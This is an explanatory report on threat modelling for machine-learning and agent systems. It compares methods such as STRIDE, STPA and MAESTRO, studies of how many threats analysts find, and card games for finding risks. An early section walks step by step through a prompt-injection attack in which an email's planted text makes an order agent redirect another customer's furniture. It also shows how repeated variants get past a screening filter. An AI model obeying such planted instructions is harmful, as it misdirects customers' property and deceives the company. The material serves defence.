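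The table lists the data flows in this design and marks those that an outsider can write into. *Trident* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, assumes that attackers control the body of an email and any free text that a tool returns, but that the sender's address recorded by the mail server is reliable. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Flow | What it carries | Can an outsider write into it? |
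|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer to agent | The text and attachments of an email | Yes, with nothing more than an email account |
| 2. Mail server to agent | The sender's address | No, provided the server catches forged addresses |
| 3. Staff to agent | The company's standing instructions | No |
| 4. Agent to document search | Search terms | Indirectly |
| 5. Document search to agent | Passages from policies, manuals and old letters | Yes, if the documents include anything customers wrote |
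| 6. Order database to agent | Items, prices, addresses and delivery notes | Yes, in the delivery notes, which customers type |
| 7. Agent to order tool | A request to change an order | Indirectly |
| 8. Order tool to order database | The new details | Indirectly, if the tool accepts every request |
| 9. Agent to customer | A reply | Indirectly, and the outsider can read it |
| 10. Agent to log | A record of what the agent did | Indirectly |
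| 11. Vendor to company | The model and its updates | Yes, if the outsider's writing reached the training data |

The word "indirectly" appears so often because an agent mixes data with instructions, which an analyst can follow separately in conventional software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that the two mix because instructions reach the agent as text and any text may contain instructions. An outsider who can write into flow 1 may therefore influence everything the model produces afterwards, leaving only the standing instructions and the sender's address unaffected.

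An attack could go through the system as follows.

1. An outsider sends an email that looks like a question about delivery times. Part of it is worded as an instruction to send another customer's order to a new address.
2. The agent adds the email to the text that the model is reading, alongside the company's standing instructions.
3. The model has no dependable way to tell whose instructions are whose. It treats the planted text as part of its task and looks up the order.
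4. The model asks the order tool to change the address.
5. The tool checks that the request came from the agent and that the agent is allowed to change addresses. Both are true, so the tool writes the new address to the database.
6. The warehouse ships the furniture to the outsider, and the log shows an ordinary change of address.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes seven trust boundaries in agent systems, where assumptions about safety may stop holding, and notes that a single attack may cross several. This attack crosses three: from outside content to the agent, from the model's plan to a real action, and from the agent to a tool. A reviewer who looked at the mail system and the order tool separately could easily approve both.

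The company could try to stop the attack at step 2 by screening emails for planted instructions. Suppose the screen catches 99 out of 100 malicious emails, and each attempt is independent. An outsider who sends 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and sending them costs almost nothing. Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Dark Reading in 2024 that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of screening rules.

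Stopping the attack at step 5 is better. The order tool checks who is calling it but not which customer the request is for. The company could add a rule in conventional code that the order must belong to the person whose address the mail server recorded. This rule would apply regardless of what the model outputs. However, the tool would also refuse an office manager who writes from a personal account about the firm's order. And if the mail server doesn't reliably catch forged addresses, the company will need another check, such as asking customers to log in and confirm changes.

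The analysts also have to update the diagram when the product changes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the step from an agent's memory to a later session as a trust boundary. If the company lets the agent keep notes about customers, text from today's email could affect an order next month, so the analysts would have to add a flow that an outsider can write into.

### Other ways to analyse the same design

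Several other methods could be used on the order agent, and they differ mainly in what the analyst examines one at a time.

| Method | What the analyst examines | A question it raises about the order agent | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berryville's analysis | A component | What did the vendor train the model on? | Dangers specific to the company's own tools |
| STRIDE | An element of a data-flow diagram | Could someone tamper with an order? | Text that changes what the model decides |
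| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | How have people attacked systems like this one? | New attacks, and accidents |
| OWASP's top-ten lists | A category of weakness | Does the agent have more power than it needs? | Harm that arises from several tools together |
| MAESTRO | A layer of an agent system, and how agents interact | Can trouble in one layer spread to another? | Differences between the design and the running system |
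| STPA | A command that one part gives another | When would changing an order cause harm? | Losses that nobody listed at the start |

STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced, is the most widely used of these. The name stands for six kinds of threat, which *ThreatForest* (2026) lists as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and considers which kinds apply to each element. For the order agent, a forged sender's address would be spoofing, and an unauthorised change to an order would be tampering. Repudiation covers a customer who asks for a change and later denies having asked. A reply that contains someone else's address would be information disclosure, and a flood of very long emails could deny service to everyone else. An outsider who gains the agent's power over orders has elevated their privileges.

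The attack in the example counts as both tampering and elevation of privilege, but an analyst will find it only after realising that an email can give the model instructions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) says that frameworks such as STRIDE describe threats as concrete system actions and don't naturally cover an attacker who influences the model's reasoning. It also reports that all 38 threats in a later list of threats to agents' tools fitted into STRIDE's six categories. STRIDE is therefore good for classifying prompt injection once an analyst has thought of it, but less likely to help them think of it.

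Researchers have adapted STRIDE to machine learning. In STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, the analyst lists the assets at each stage of machine learning, such as the training data and the finished model, and works out how each could fail. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE's six, for attacks specific to AI agents.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, works in the opposite direction, from known attacks to the system. It extends MITRE's older catalogue of techniques that intruders use against ordinary computers. The furniture company's staff can use it to get ideas they would not have had themselves. But they can't learn from it that their order tool fails to check which customer a request is for, since that is a fact about their own design.

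The lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, are shorter and more abstract. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models, as OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* shows. Another entry, excessive agency, covers systems with more power than they need and fits the order agent well. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents, which includes attacks that hijack an agent's goal.

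*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods on a real system that resembles the order agent. The system belongs to a small or medium-sized company, reads customers' emails and attachments, and writes market reports for them. The methods were one based on STRIDE; ADMIn, which is used to find attacks on datasets, models and inputs; and ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and other catalogues. The researchers compared the threats found with each method with OWASP's ten categories for language models, nine of which applied to the system.

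The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine categories and missed prompt injection. The other two methods covered four each, including prompt injection. Five categories, including excessive agency and the supply chain, were not covered by any of the three methods. The researchers studied only one system and had to judge which threats matched which category, so the exact counts could easily differ elsewhere. The gap still matters for the furniture company, because excessive agency is what allows a misleading email to cause a lost delivery.

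Seven of the company's developers then read a report of the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The developers had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings reflect how useful the results looked to them, not which method they could keep using over time.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), was designed for agents and divides a system into seven layers. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and listed 48 threats. They then ran a STRIDE-based program on the same protocol without giving it their list, and its results fully or partly matched 32 of the 48 threats.

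STRIDE found eight of the nine threats involving parties who act with authority they shouldn't have, but only six of the ten in which a payment is validly signed but doesn't reflect what the user wanted. These payment threats resemble the address change in the order agent, where every formal check succeeds. The comparison can't show that MAESTRO is better overall, because Aviv and colleagues measured STRIDE against a list they had made with MAESTRO and ran the program only once for each of five protocol setups.

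### Starting from the harm

STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson developed it, and engineers use it on aircraft and cars. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if no single part breaks. Its basic unit is the control action, which here means a command that one part of the system gives another. (This is a different sense of "control" from a measure that reduces risk.)

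*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages, which would go roughly as follows for the order agent.

1. **List the losses.** A customer doesn't get their furniture, the company loses money, or private information gets out. The analysts then describe the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to these losses. One hazard is an order record that doesn't match what the customer wants.
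2. **Draw who controls what.** The agent commands the order tool, the tool changes the database, and information about the result comes back. Managers also belong in the diagram, since they can switch the agent off.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask when each command could cause harm.
4. **Work out why each could happen.** A malicious email is one possible cause of a wrong address, and two customers with the same name are another.

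In the third stage of STPA, the analyst considers four possibilities. The agent might fail to change an address when a customer has moved. It might change an address when it shouldn't. It might make the right change too late, after the warehouse has loaded the van. Or it might let an action last too long, for example by keeping access to a customer's order after answering their question. Only some of these need an attacker, which is the method's main advantage over a catalogue of attacks. STPA also covers cases where the command is correct but the controlled process never receives it or doesn't carry it out properly, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes can also result in harm.

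Doshi and colleagues applied an adapted form of STPA to an agent that manages a calendar. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the coworkers involved, giving the appointment as the reason. This discloses private health information without any attack or tool failure.

The researchers derived requirements from the losses, then turned those requirements into rules that software outside the agent could enforce. The rules forbid some flows, require others, allow some freely, and make the rest subject to the user's approval. The furniture company might forbid the agent to email one customer's details to another, and require it to notify the old contact address whenever a delivery address changes.

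Doshi and colleagues then described the calendar system in a formal language and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were left out but found none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The result applies to the formal description, not yet to a working agent, and it depends on somebody labelling private information correctly.

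STPA takes a lot of work, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) acknowledges. Google tried it on the reliability of one of its services, and Mylius reports that two engineers spent five months on it part-time. They found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done the analysis beforehand. That is encouraging, but important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

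### Ranking three risks

*RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, so an analyst who uses it would want a safeguard against every serious loss, however unlikely. A company with a limited budget also has to decide what to fix first. A common way to decide is to multiply how often each loss is likely to happen by how much it would cost each time.

All the figures below are invented.

| Risk | Incidents per year | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year | Rank |
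|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the wrong order by mistake | 40 | $200 | $8,000 | 1 |
| A malicious email redirects an order | 4 | $1,500 | $6,000 | 2 |
| The agent reveals a confidential document in a reply | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 3 |

If leaks of the confidential document are three times as likely as the analysts thought, the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 incidents per year and the expected loss from $5,000 to $15,000. The leak then moves from last place to first, and the mistaken changes drop to second and the redirected orders to third.

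An error of that size would be hard to notice. The first estimate means about one leak in ten years, and the second about one in three. If leaks happen independently, the company's chance of a first year without one is 90% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher rate, so a year without leaks would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The estimate for malicious emails is also shaky because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again.

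The ranking also depends on how the company has set up the system. Aviv and colleagues scored their 48 threats separately for each of the five setups, and only eight reached the "high" band in any setup. If the furniture company's agent could search only published manuals, there would be little reason to include the leak in the table.

Comparing the controls as well as the risks can help. Suppose the rule that an order must belong to the sender stops nine out of ten redirected orders and half of the mistaken changes. It would save $5,400 a year on redirected orders and $4,000 on mistaken changes, or $9,400 in total. Removing confidential documents from the agent's search would save up to $5,000 a year on the first estimate and $15,000 on the second. The tripled likelihood also changes which control saves more. But if each control takes only a few days to build, the company should build both,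 and then it doesn't need to know which estimate was right.

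## How complete and reliable are the resulting lists of risks?

A company can only rank the risks that somebody has thought of. If the furniture company's analysts never notice that customers can write into the delivery notes, that risk will be missing from their table. It therefore matters how much a list leaves out and whether another group of analysts would have produced a similar one.

### Shostack's review of the BIML-78

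On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack writes that he found some entries in the 2020 analysis hard to tell apart, such as `raw:1:data confidentiality` and `raw:3:storage`. He expects a risk to stored data to include both theft and tampering, but much of the confidentiality entry is about information leaking through a trained model's answers, so he was unsure which problems to look for under each heading. Other risks, such as an attacker tampering with inputs, appear under several components, which made the list feel redundant to him.

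He also objects that the list mixes different kinds of entries. Text encoding looks to him like something an attacker could exploit, insecure storage like something that could go wrong, and legal trouble like the effect of something going wrong. This mixture can distort a ranking. Suppose a model trained on private letters repeats a passage to a stranger, and the writer of the letters then demands that the company delete them. The leak fits both `raw:1:data confidentiality` and `model:4:training set reveal`, and the demand fits `raw:4:legal`. A team that estimated a yearly loss for each entry and added up the estimates would count one leak three times.

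Shostack also complains that the analysis doesn't explain when or how to use its lists. STRIDE gives people six words to remember while they look at a diagram, but the BIML-78 seems to him more like a library. He asks whether the plan is for senior engineers to discuss it over a series of meetings. He concludes that the work is "more usefully viewed as an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though he thinks someone could build a tool from it.

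McGraw and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They write that they did the work mostly for themselves, to organise their own thinking, and they call the long list dauntingly large. They intend it as a guide for people analysing specific systems, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning likewise describes its 2024 list as a baseline. McGraw and colleagues suggest matching a system's parts to the nine components and considering the risks listed under each. This short procedure leaves each team to decide who should take part and when to stop, so two teams could get very different results from the same list.

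Shostack points out that people could test how well the document works for its intended readers, who are machine-learning engineers, security staff, and specialists in machine-learning security. He suspects it works best for the specialists.

### What the 2020 analysis leaves out

McGraw and colleagues say in their discussion of known attacks that they will mostly ignore attacks on infrastructure, meaning the software and machines that a learning system runs on. A few entries touch on it, such as the one about models on remote servers. The limit makes sense for describing what is new about machine learning, since security teams already have plenty of guidance on protecting servers, but attackers can still target the infrastructure.

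Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, give an idea of how much these lists can miss. They searched 845 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub and nine Python packages, and collected 226 published vulnerabilities. Many were ordinary bugs, such as buffer overflows and errors that let an attacker crash a program. Some came from other software that the projects included. TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building models, was affected by 16 vulnerabilities in the database program SQLite and 17 in curl, a data-transfer tool. A team could review every risk in the BIML-78 without noticing that its copy of curl was out of date. The counts don't show which projects are least secure, however, because a project that looks for its own bugs and publishes them will have more on record.

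The 2020 analysis also offers no controls for its ten system-wide risks. One is `system:5:error propagation`, where a model's mistakes spread through a larger decision process. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, encountered this problem when they attacked deployed systems at Microsoft with full access to the code and models. They found that weaknesses often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data they weren't built for, and making each model more accurate did not fix this.

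Evtimov and colleagues also suggest that a system could stop answering anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row, since even attackers who knew everything about the system seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They add that sudden changes in a model's judgement during a video could be a sign of an attack, since a physical object designed to fool the model often worked in some frames and failed in others.

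### How many threats do analysts find?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, measured how well people find threats with STRIDE. The 57 participants, master's students in computer science, worked in teams over three successive years of a university course. After lectures on the method, the teams analysed a system that lets a newspaper publisher produce and sell digital editions. They had about 50 pages of documentation, four hours in a laboratory and about ten days to finish at home.

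For the first two years, two of the researchers marked the reports independently, using Microsoft's catalogue of threats as the answer key. They calculated two figures for each team:

precision = correct threats listed / all threats listed

recall = correct threats listed / (correct threats listed + threats missed)

Precision averaged 0.81, so about four in five of the threats on a typical list were correct. Recall averaged only 0.36, or 0.29 without one exceptional team.

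The teams could analyse the whole system or only the part that certain people use. The table groups the ten teams from the first two years by what they chose.

| What the teams analysed | Correct threats found by each team | Threats missed by the same teams |
|---|---|---|
| Part used by consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 | 45, 22, 2 |
| Part used by journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 | 52, 47, 44, 44 |
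| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 | 48, 45, 38 |

Three teams that had the same training and documents and analysed the same part of the system found 15, 38 and 53 threats. Scandariato and colleagues don't report how many of these were the same threats, but the team that found 15 must have missed most of the 53 that another team found.

The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours, about half of it writing up the threats, and there was no link between hours worked and the number of correct threats. Teams that found more threats tended to rate the search as harder. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A company should therefore be careful about judging an analysis by how confident the analysts feel.

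In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, though only one researcher marked these reports. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) also describes the student study's values for a version of STRIDE as similar.

Experienced analysts might do better than students who had just learned the method. But the answer key may also have overstated the students' performance, because it did not count overlooked threats that were absent from Microsoft's catalogue. This matters for machine learning, where a STRIDE-based method failed to find prompt injection in the test by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

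Even so, the analysis improved the students' work. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams mostly assumed the system would know who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check they were dealing with the real publisher. These are impressions from four teams, but they suggest that an incomplete list can still lead to a safer design.

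### Comparing two lists

Pooling the lists of several teams is one way to fill the gaps. In the two categories with the most missed threats, Scandariato and colleagues looked for threats that teams kept forgetting and found none. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, so different teams probably missed different threats. If three teams each had an independent 36% chance of finding any given threat, together they would find about 74% of the threats (1 − 0.64³). Real teams would probably find fewer, because some threats are harder for everyone to find.

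A company has no complete list of threats to check its own against, but it can estimate how many are missing by comparing lists from two teams that worked separately. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 20 real threats, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats. If it also found half of all the threats, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both teams missed five. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones.

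The company could use the same check on a list written by a program. The STRIDE-based program that Aviv and colleagues ran at least partly matched two-thirds of their threats, but this figure can't be compared with the students' 36% because the systems and answer keys differed. A fair test would give people and the program the same system, mark both lists against the same key, and run the program several times to see how much its answers vary.

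### Threat modelling in New York City

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied what happened when New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, took up threat modelling. In 2017, 25 of its 67 employees learned Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. They identified the asset their work most depended on, what it needed to function and what could make those things fail, and then planned defences. They practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* in a one-hour class. Each then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job, taking 37 minutes on average to produce a plan.

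Together the plans contained 147 measures. The participants considered about a third of them new, and another third improvements on existing defences. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but rated eight of those only "somewhat likely" to do so. They found only 16 plans detailed enough to carry out. One analyst's plan consisted of testing a backup system, "better change control" and "better roll back procedures". To check the leaders' judgement, the researchers had added a fictitious participant's answers, which both leaders spotted.

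Over the next 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 attempted intrusions, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led staff to fix three weaknesses in public web servers. These measures covered areas that the organisation's earlier defences didn't, so Stevens and colleagues could attribute each result to a particular new measure.

The study had no control group, so it could not show that the method itself led to the useful measures. The staff might also have come up with useful measures if someone had given them two hours to suggest improvements. Nobody measured what the plans had missed. Thirteen of the 25 participants said they had discovered nothing new, although some of them thought the method helped them organise or emphasise what they already knew.

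The answers also depended on people's jobs. Sixteen of the 18 technical staff chose a digital tool, such as a firewall, as the most important asset. Four of the six people in support roles chose something else, such as funding, policies or relationships with other agencies. One participant worried that a large turnover of staff after a political change could stop some projects. Engineers alone would probably not have listed that risk, which is a good reason to include people from outside the technical team.

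Neither this study nor the one with students involved a machine-learning system. People would probably miss at least as many threats in a kind of system they knew less well.

### Comparing the lists with recorded attacks

Another way to check a list of risks is to compare it with what attackers do. Tidjon and Khomh set out to study 89 attack scenarios. They took 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI), and 14 from academic papers.

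The useful evidence is much smaller than the total. Only 13 of the 60 news reports described recognisable techniques, and the researchers merged similar ones, leaving eight cases. They could therefore map only 37 scenarios to techniques, including the 14 academic papers. Several of the eight news cases were not attacks on machine-learning systems. In one, criminals cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, and in another someone stole $50 million in a cryptocurrency hack.

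The 15 ATLAS cases are the most relevant. Judging by their titles, seven were attempts to get malware, a false face or something similar past a model, and two involved poisoning. This fits the 2020 ranking, which puts adversarial examples first and poisoning second. But researchers and companies' own red teams carried out some of these attacks, so the cases partly reflect what researchers found interesting. The academic papers have the same problem, since McGraw and colleagues drew on work by some of the same researchers. An attack's absence from the record is also weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company may never notice that someone has poisoned its data.

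One ATLAS case involves a misconfigured system at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. An analyst who looked only for ways to fool or poison the model could have missed the misconfiguration.

### The top risks of 2020 and 2024

Evtimov and colleagues disputed the importance of adversarial examples in the same year that McGraw and colleagues ranked them first. They concluded that the most studied kind, tiny changes to an image's pixels, was not a significant concern for deployed systems. They argued that most real attackers can't change individual pixels in the image that reaches a model, and those who can don't need to keep the changes small. They considered cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop. In one experiment they cite, researchers made a self-driving system stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around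 a road.

Whether the 2020 ranking was right therefore depends on how broadly one reads the entry on adversarial examples. McGraw and colleagues define these as malicious inputs that often, but not always, involve very small changes. That definition covers the projected stop sign and arguably also prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's 2025 list. The general warning about malicious inputs has held up well, but a team that took it to mean only invisible changes to images would have prepared for the wrong attacks.

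Recursive pollution, the top risk of 2024, is much harder to check against a record of incidents. The damage builds up gradually, and measuring it would require knowing how much machine-written text vendors train on and how much of that text is wrong, which vendors don't disclose. The case for ranking it first rests on an argument about how models lose information, not on recorded harm. A company that uses a rented model will probably have more urgent risks, such as an order tool that accepts every request.

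### What practitioners know

A list of risks also has to reach people who can use it. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, before chatbots became common in companies. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security, and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% claimed knowledge of all three. The share among all practitioners may well have been lower, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and an online group about defending models, and because some people declined to take part when they felt they knew too little.

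Twenty-four participants said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Their descriptions varied:

- Five described a problem specific to machine learning. Three of these involved misleading inputs, but two of the three concerned self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two were cases of poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
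- Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave too little detail to classify.

These numbers are small, but they support the worry about scope, because companies that prepared only for attacks on models would not have been ready for much of what these participants reported.

In the clearest case of poisoning, employees of a partner company who labeled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they felt that automation threatened their jobs. Yet participants who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't access their data. McGraw and colleagues include both false labels and malicious insiders among their risks, so their list could have corrected this common assumption.

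How much people worry about an attack is a poor guide to its danger. Grosse and colleagues asked about a made-up attack in which training data would delete a model. Some participants were very concerned about it, though average concern was lower than for the real attacks. Participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. If a company's staff are not very worried, it may only be because few of them know the subject.

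Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at small European companies and asked them to draw their systems. Many mixed up attacks on models with other security problems, and might go from misleading inputs to cryptographic keys in the same sentence. Most academic research looked at a single model, but the participants often described whole workflows, sometimes with several models. They might have struggled with the terms in the BIML-78, but they could already draw the kind of diagram that an architectural risk analysis starts from.

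## How do card games help a team find risks in its own system?

A team that can draw its system still needs a way to connect the drawing to a long list of risks, and Shostack complained that the BIML-78 doesn't explain how. His own solution for ordinary software was a card game, Elevation of Privilege. According to Shostack & Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, he created it at Microsoft in 2010 after hearing Laurie Williams, a researcher at North Carolina State University, describe her game Protection Poker. Shostack writes in *Elevation of Privilege* that the game is meant to draw people who are not security practitioners into threat modelling. In 2024 a Norwegian developer combined the game with the Berryville risks to make a deck for machine learning.

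### The rules of Elevation of Privilege

The deck has 74 cards, as Equinor's *Extension*, a workshop guide from the Norwegian energy company, notes. Its six suits are the six kinds of threat in STRIDE, and nearly every card describes one threat in a sentence. Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege Instructions* (2009) give these rules for three to six players:

1. The team draws a diagram of its system, and someone deals out all the cards.
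2. The player with the 3 of Tampering starts, and play goes clockwise. Everyone who has a card in the suit that the first player chose must play one.
3. Each player reads out their card, explains how the threat applies to the system, and records it. If they can't connect it to the system, play moves on.
4. The highest card in that suit wins the round, or trick. A player who has run out of the suit can play an Elevation of Privilege card, which beats every other suit.
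5. A player scores one point for a threat they have connected to the system and another for winning the trick.

Drawing the system diagram is useful in itself because players can discover disagreements, such as about where customer data go, before the game starts. *Elevation of Privilege (EoP)*, the guide to an online version of the game, calls for a diagram of programs, data flows and data stores that the players agree is reasonably accurate.

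Dealing out all the cards gives everyone something to say. tl;dr sec's *Game On! Adding Privacy to Threat Modeling* summarises a talk by Shostack and Mark Vinkovits, who managed application security at the software company LogMeIn. They argued that taking turns makes people pay attention without anyone having to demand it. A game also lets a junior engineer suggest that a senior colleague's component is insecure, because the subject came from the card. Following suit keeps the group on one kind of threat, such as tampering, for a whole round, so several people look for it in the same system.

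The scoring rule does the most to turn a general list into an analysis. Without it, the players could read out 74 threats and learn nothing about their own design. But it also rewards far-fetched connections, so Microsoft suggests settling arguments by asking whether the team would accept a bug report, a feature request or a design change for the threat. If so, the threat counts. Microsoft concedes that threats that fail this test may also be real. This matters for a team that rents a language model, because it can't fix what the vendor did in training and might dismiss those risks too quickly.

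The six aces make up for some of what the deck leaves out, because a player who plays one must think of a threat that is on no other card. In one optional variant, other players can also add their own threats to any card, for a point each. Microsoft suggests limiting this to 60 seconds.

The final score is a poor measure of security. The extra point for winning a trick depends on the card's value, so a trivial threat on a king can earn more than a disastrous one on a 4. The team still has to rank its risks after the game.

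### A hand about the order agent

Suppose four employees of the furniture company are playing the card game using the diagram of their order agent. The cards in this hand are from Microsoft's deck, but the conversation is invented. Late in the game, the developer starts the trick with a Tampering card.

| Player | Card | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 of Tampering: an attacker can write to stored data that the code relies on | He points to the order database, because customers type the delivery notes and the agent reads them | 1 |
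| Warehouse manager | 7 of Tampering: an attacker can get around permissions because the code doesn't put names into a standard form before checking them | She doesn't know what this means, and nobody else can connect it to the diagram | 0 |
| Customer service manager | 8 of Tampering: an attacker can alter data on the network because nothing protects them | He suggests the link between the agent and the order tool, but the developer explains that the link already detects altered messages | 1 |
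| Security engineer | King of Elevation of Privilege: an attacker can inject a command that the system runs with greater powers | She has no Tampering cards left. She says that an email could tell the agent to redirect another customer's order | 2 |

The customer service manager gets his point because threats that the team has already dealt with still count under the online guide. Talking about existing controls helps newcomers see how a threat leads to a defence.

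The developer objects to the last card, since the agent's standing instructions forbid it to change other people's orders. The engineer replies that the model might obey the email instead. They turn to Microsoft's question and agree that they would change the order tool, so she writes:

- Threat: an email can make the agent change another customer's order.
- Place on the diagram: from the customer's email, through the agent, to the order tool.
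- Test: write from one test account and ask for a change to another account's order.
- Change: the order tool refuses unless the order belongs to the sender.
- Responsible: the developer.

This meets Microsoft's standard that a threat should be clear, testable and possible to address. The card supplied only the general idea, and the players had to work out where the threat applied, how to test for it and how to fix it. The engineer also had to know that text in an email can act as a command, which isn't on Microsoft's card because the card was written for conventional software.

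### Turning the BIML-78 into a deck

A deck about machine learning could give players that missing hint. Sørensen (2024) describes one in *Elevation of MLsec* that he began making to learn the subject himself. It has 48 risk cards and four wildcards for risks that players think of themselves. Most of the risks on the cards come from the BIML-78, and a few from Berryville's later analysis of language models and from OWASP's list. The cards don't include controls for these risks.

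An ordinary deck has four suits, so Sørensen merged Berryville's nine components and its system-wide category into four groups: dataset, input, model and output. Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game*, a shop page for the deck, explains which components went into each suit. The table compares the number of risks Berryville lists for each suit's components with the number of cards available in that suit, assuming one wildcard per suit.

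| Suit | Berryville components | Risks on Berryville's list | Cards available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets | 28 | 12 |
| Model | Learning algorithm, evaluation, model | 23 | 12 |
| Input | Inputs | 5 | 12 |
| Output | Outputs | 7 | 12 |
| Spread over the suits | Inference algorithm, whole system | 16 | |
| Total | | 79 | 48 |

At least 31 of Berryville's entries therefore have no card of their own. Sørensen, who worked at the software company Kantega, writes in its article *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?* that he and his colleagues picked the risks they felt suited the game best, and that the deck does not cover the whole analysis. Some of the omissions may be harmless, since Shostack had found the original list redundant.

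But because the suits are all the same size, the longest parts of the list lose the most risks. The dataset suit has room for fewer than half of Berryville's data risks, the ones McGraw most wants engineers to deal with. The game makes up for this a little by letting dataset cards beat every other suit, which gives the included data risks more weight in the scoring, though the rest are still missing from the deck.

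The deck also has no suit for the system as a whole. Kantega's article argues that a system-wide risk usually shows up most clearly in one component, so its card can go with that component. This works for some risks, but not for those like the leak of Proofpoint's spam scores through bounced mail. A player holding an output card might notice the scores in the message header, but the team would find the leak only if its diagram included the mail server.

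Sørensen suggests mixing his deck with Elevation of Privilege, because a machine-learning system is usually part of a larger one. This would add ordinary software weaknesses, which the BIML-78 mostly leaves out. The combined deck would have 126 cards and, at two minutes a card, would take more than four hours to play.

### Playing online, and PLOT4AI

Since June 2025, teams have also been able to play Elevation of MLsec on a website run by OWASP (Sydseter, 2025, *OWASP Cornucopia version 2.3 release*). The host chooses the deck, sends a link to three players and starts the game when they have joined. The site also offers Elevation of Privilege and OWASP's own game, Cornucopia, which helps developers work out security requirements. In *Does the AI do the threat modeling of your software?*, Sydseter says he has used the machine-learning deck on new AI features at his company, Admincontrol.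 He doesn't report what the players found, so his account shows only that at least one company has tried the game on a real product.

Sørensen describes PLOT4AI as a collection of threats to machine-learning systems, modelled on a privacy method called LINDDUN. People can play a game with its cards, but it is mainly a reference. A specialist preparing a review may prefer it because they can look up the relevant threats without dealing cards or keeping score. A team that has never analysed a system gets more help from the turns and scoring rule in Elevation of MLsec.

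Shostack & Associates' *Tabletop Security Games + Cards* lists dozens of other security games and distinguishes those that help players analyse a system from those that only teach. AI can also help run a game. In 2025 John Lentini made a ChatGPT version of Backdoors and Breaches, a card game about responding to incidents. That game is closer to a scenario exercise and is not about the security of AI.

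### The playtest

Sørensen tested Elevation of MLsec on 39 Norwegian IT students in their first three years of university. After a short introduction, they played for an hour in five groups of seven or eight, though the game is meant for three to six players. Afterwards, 26 of the students answered an open question about the experience, and Sørensen sorted their comments.

| Comment | Responses |
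|---|---|
| The game was instructive | 6 |
| The game or topic was interesting | 5 |
| The game was fun or engaging | 5 |
| The workshop was good | 4 |
| The rules needed better explanation | 6 |
| The game needed a clearer competitive side | 2 |
| It was unclear whether a card's number reflected the complexity of the risk | 1 |
| There was too much information in a short time | 1 |
| It was hard to see how arguing about risks affected the points | 1 |
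| The cards needed translating | 1 |

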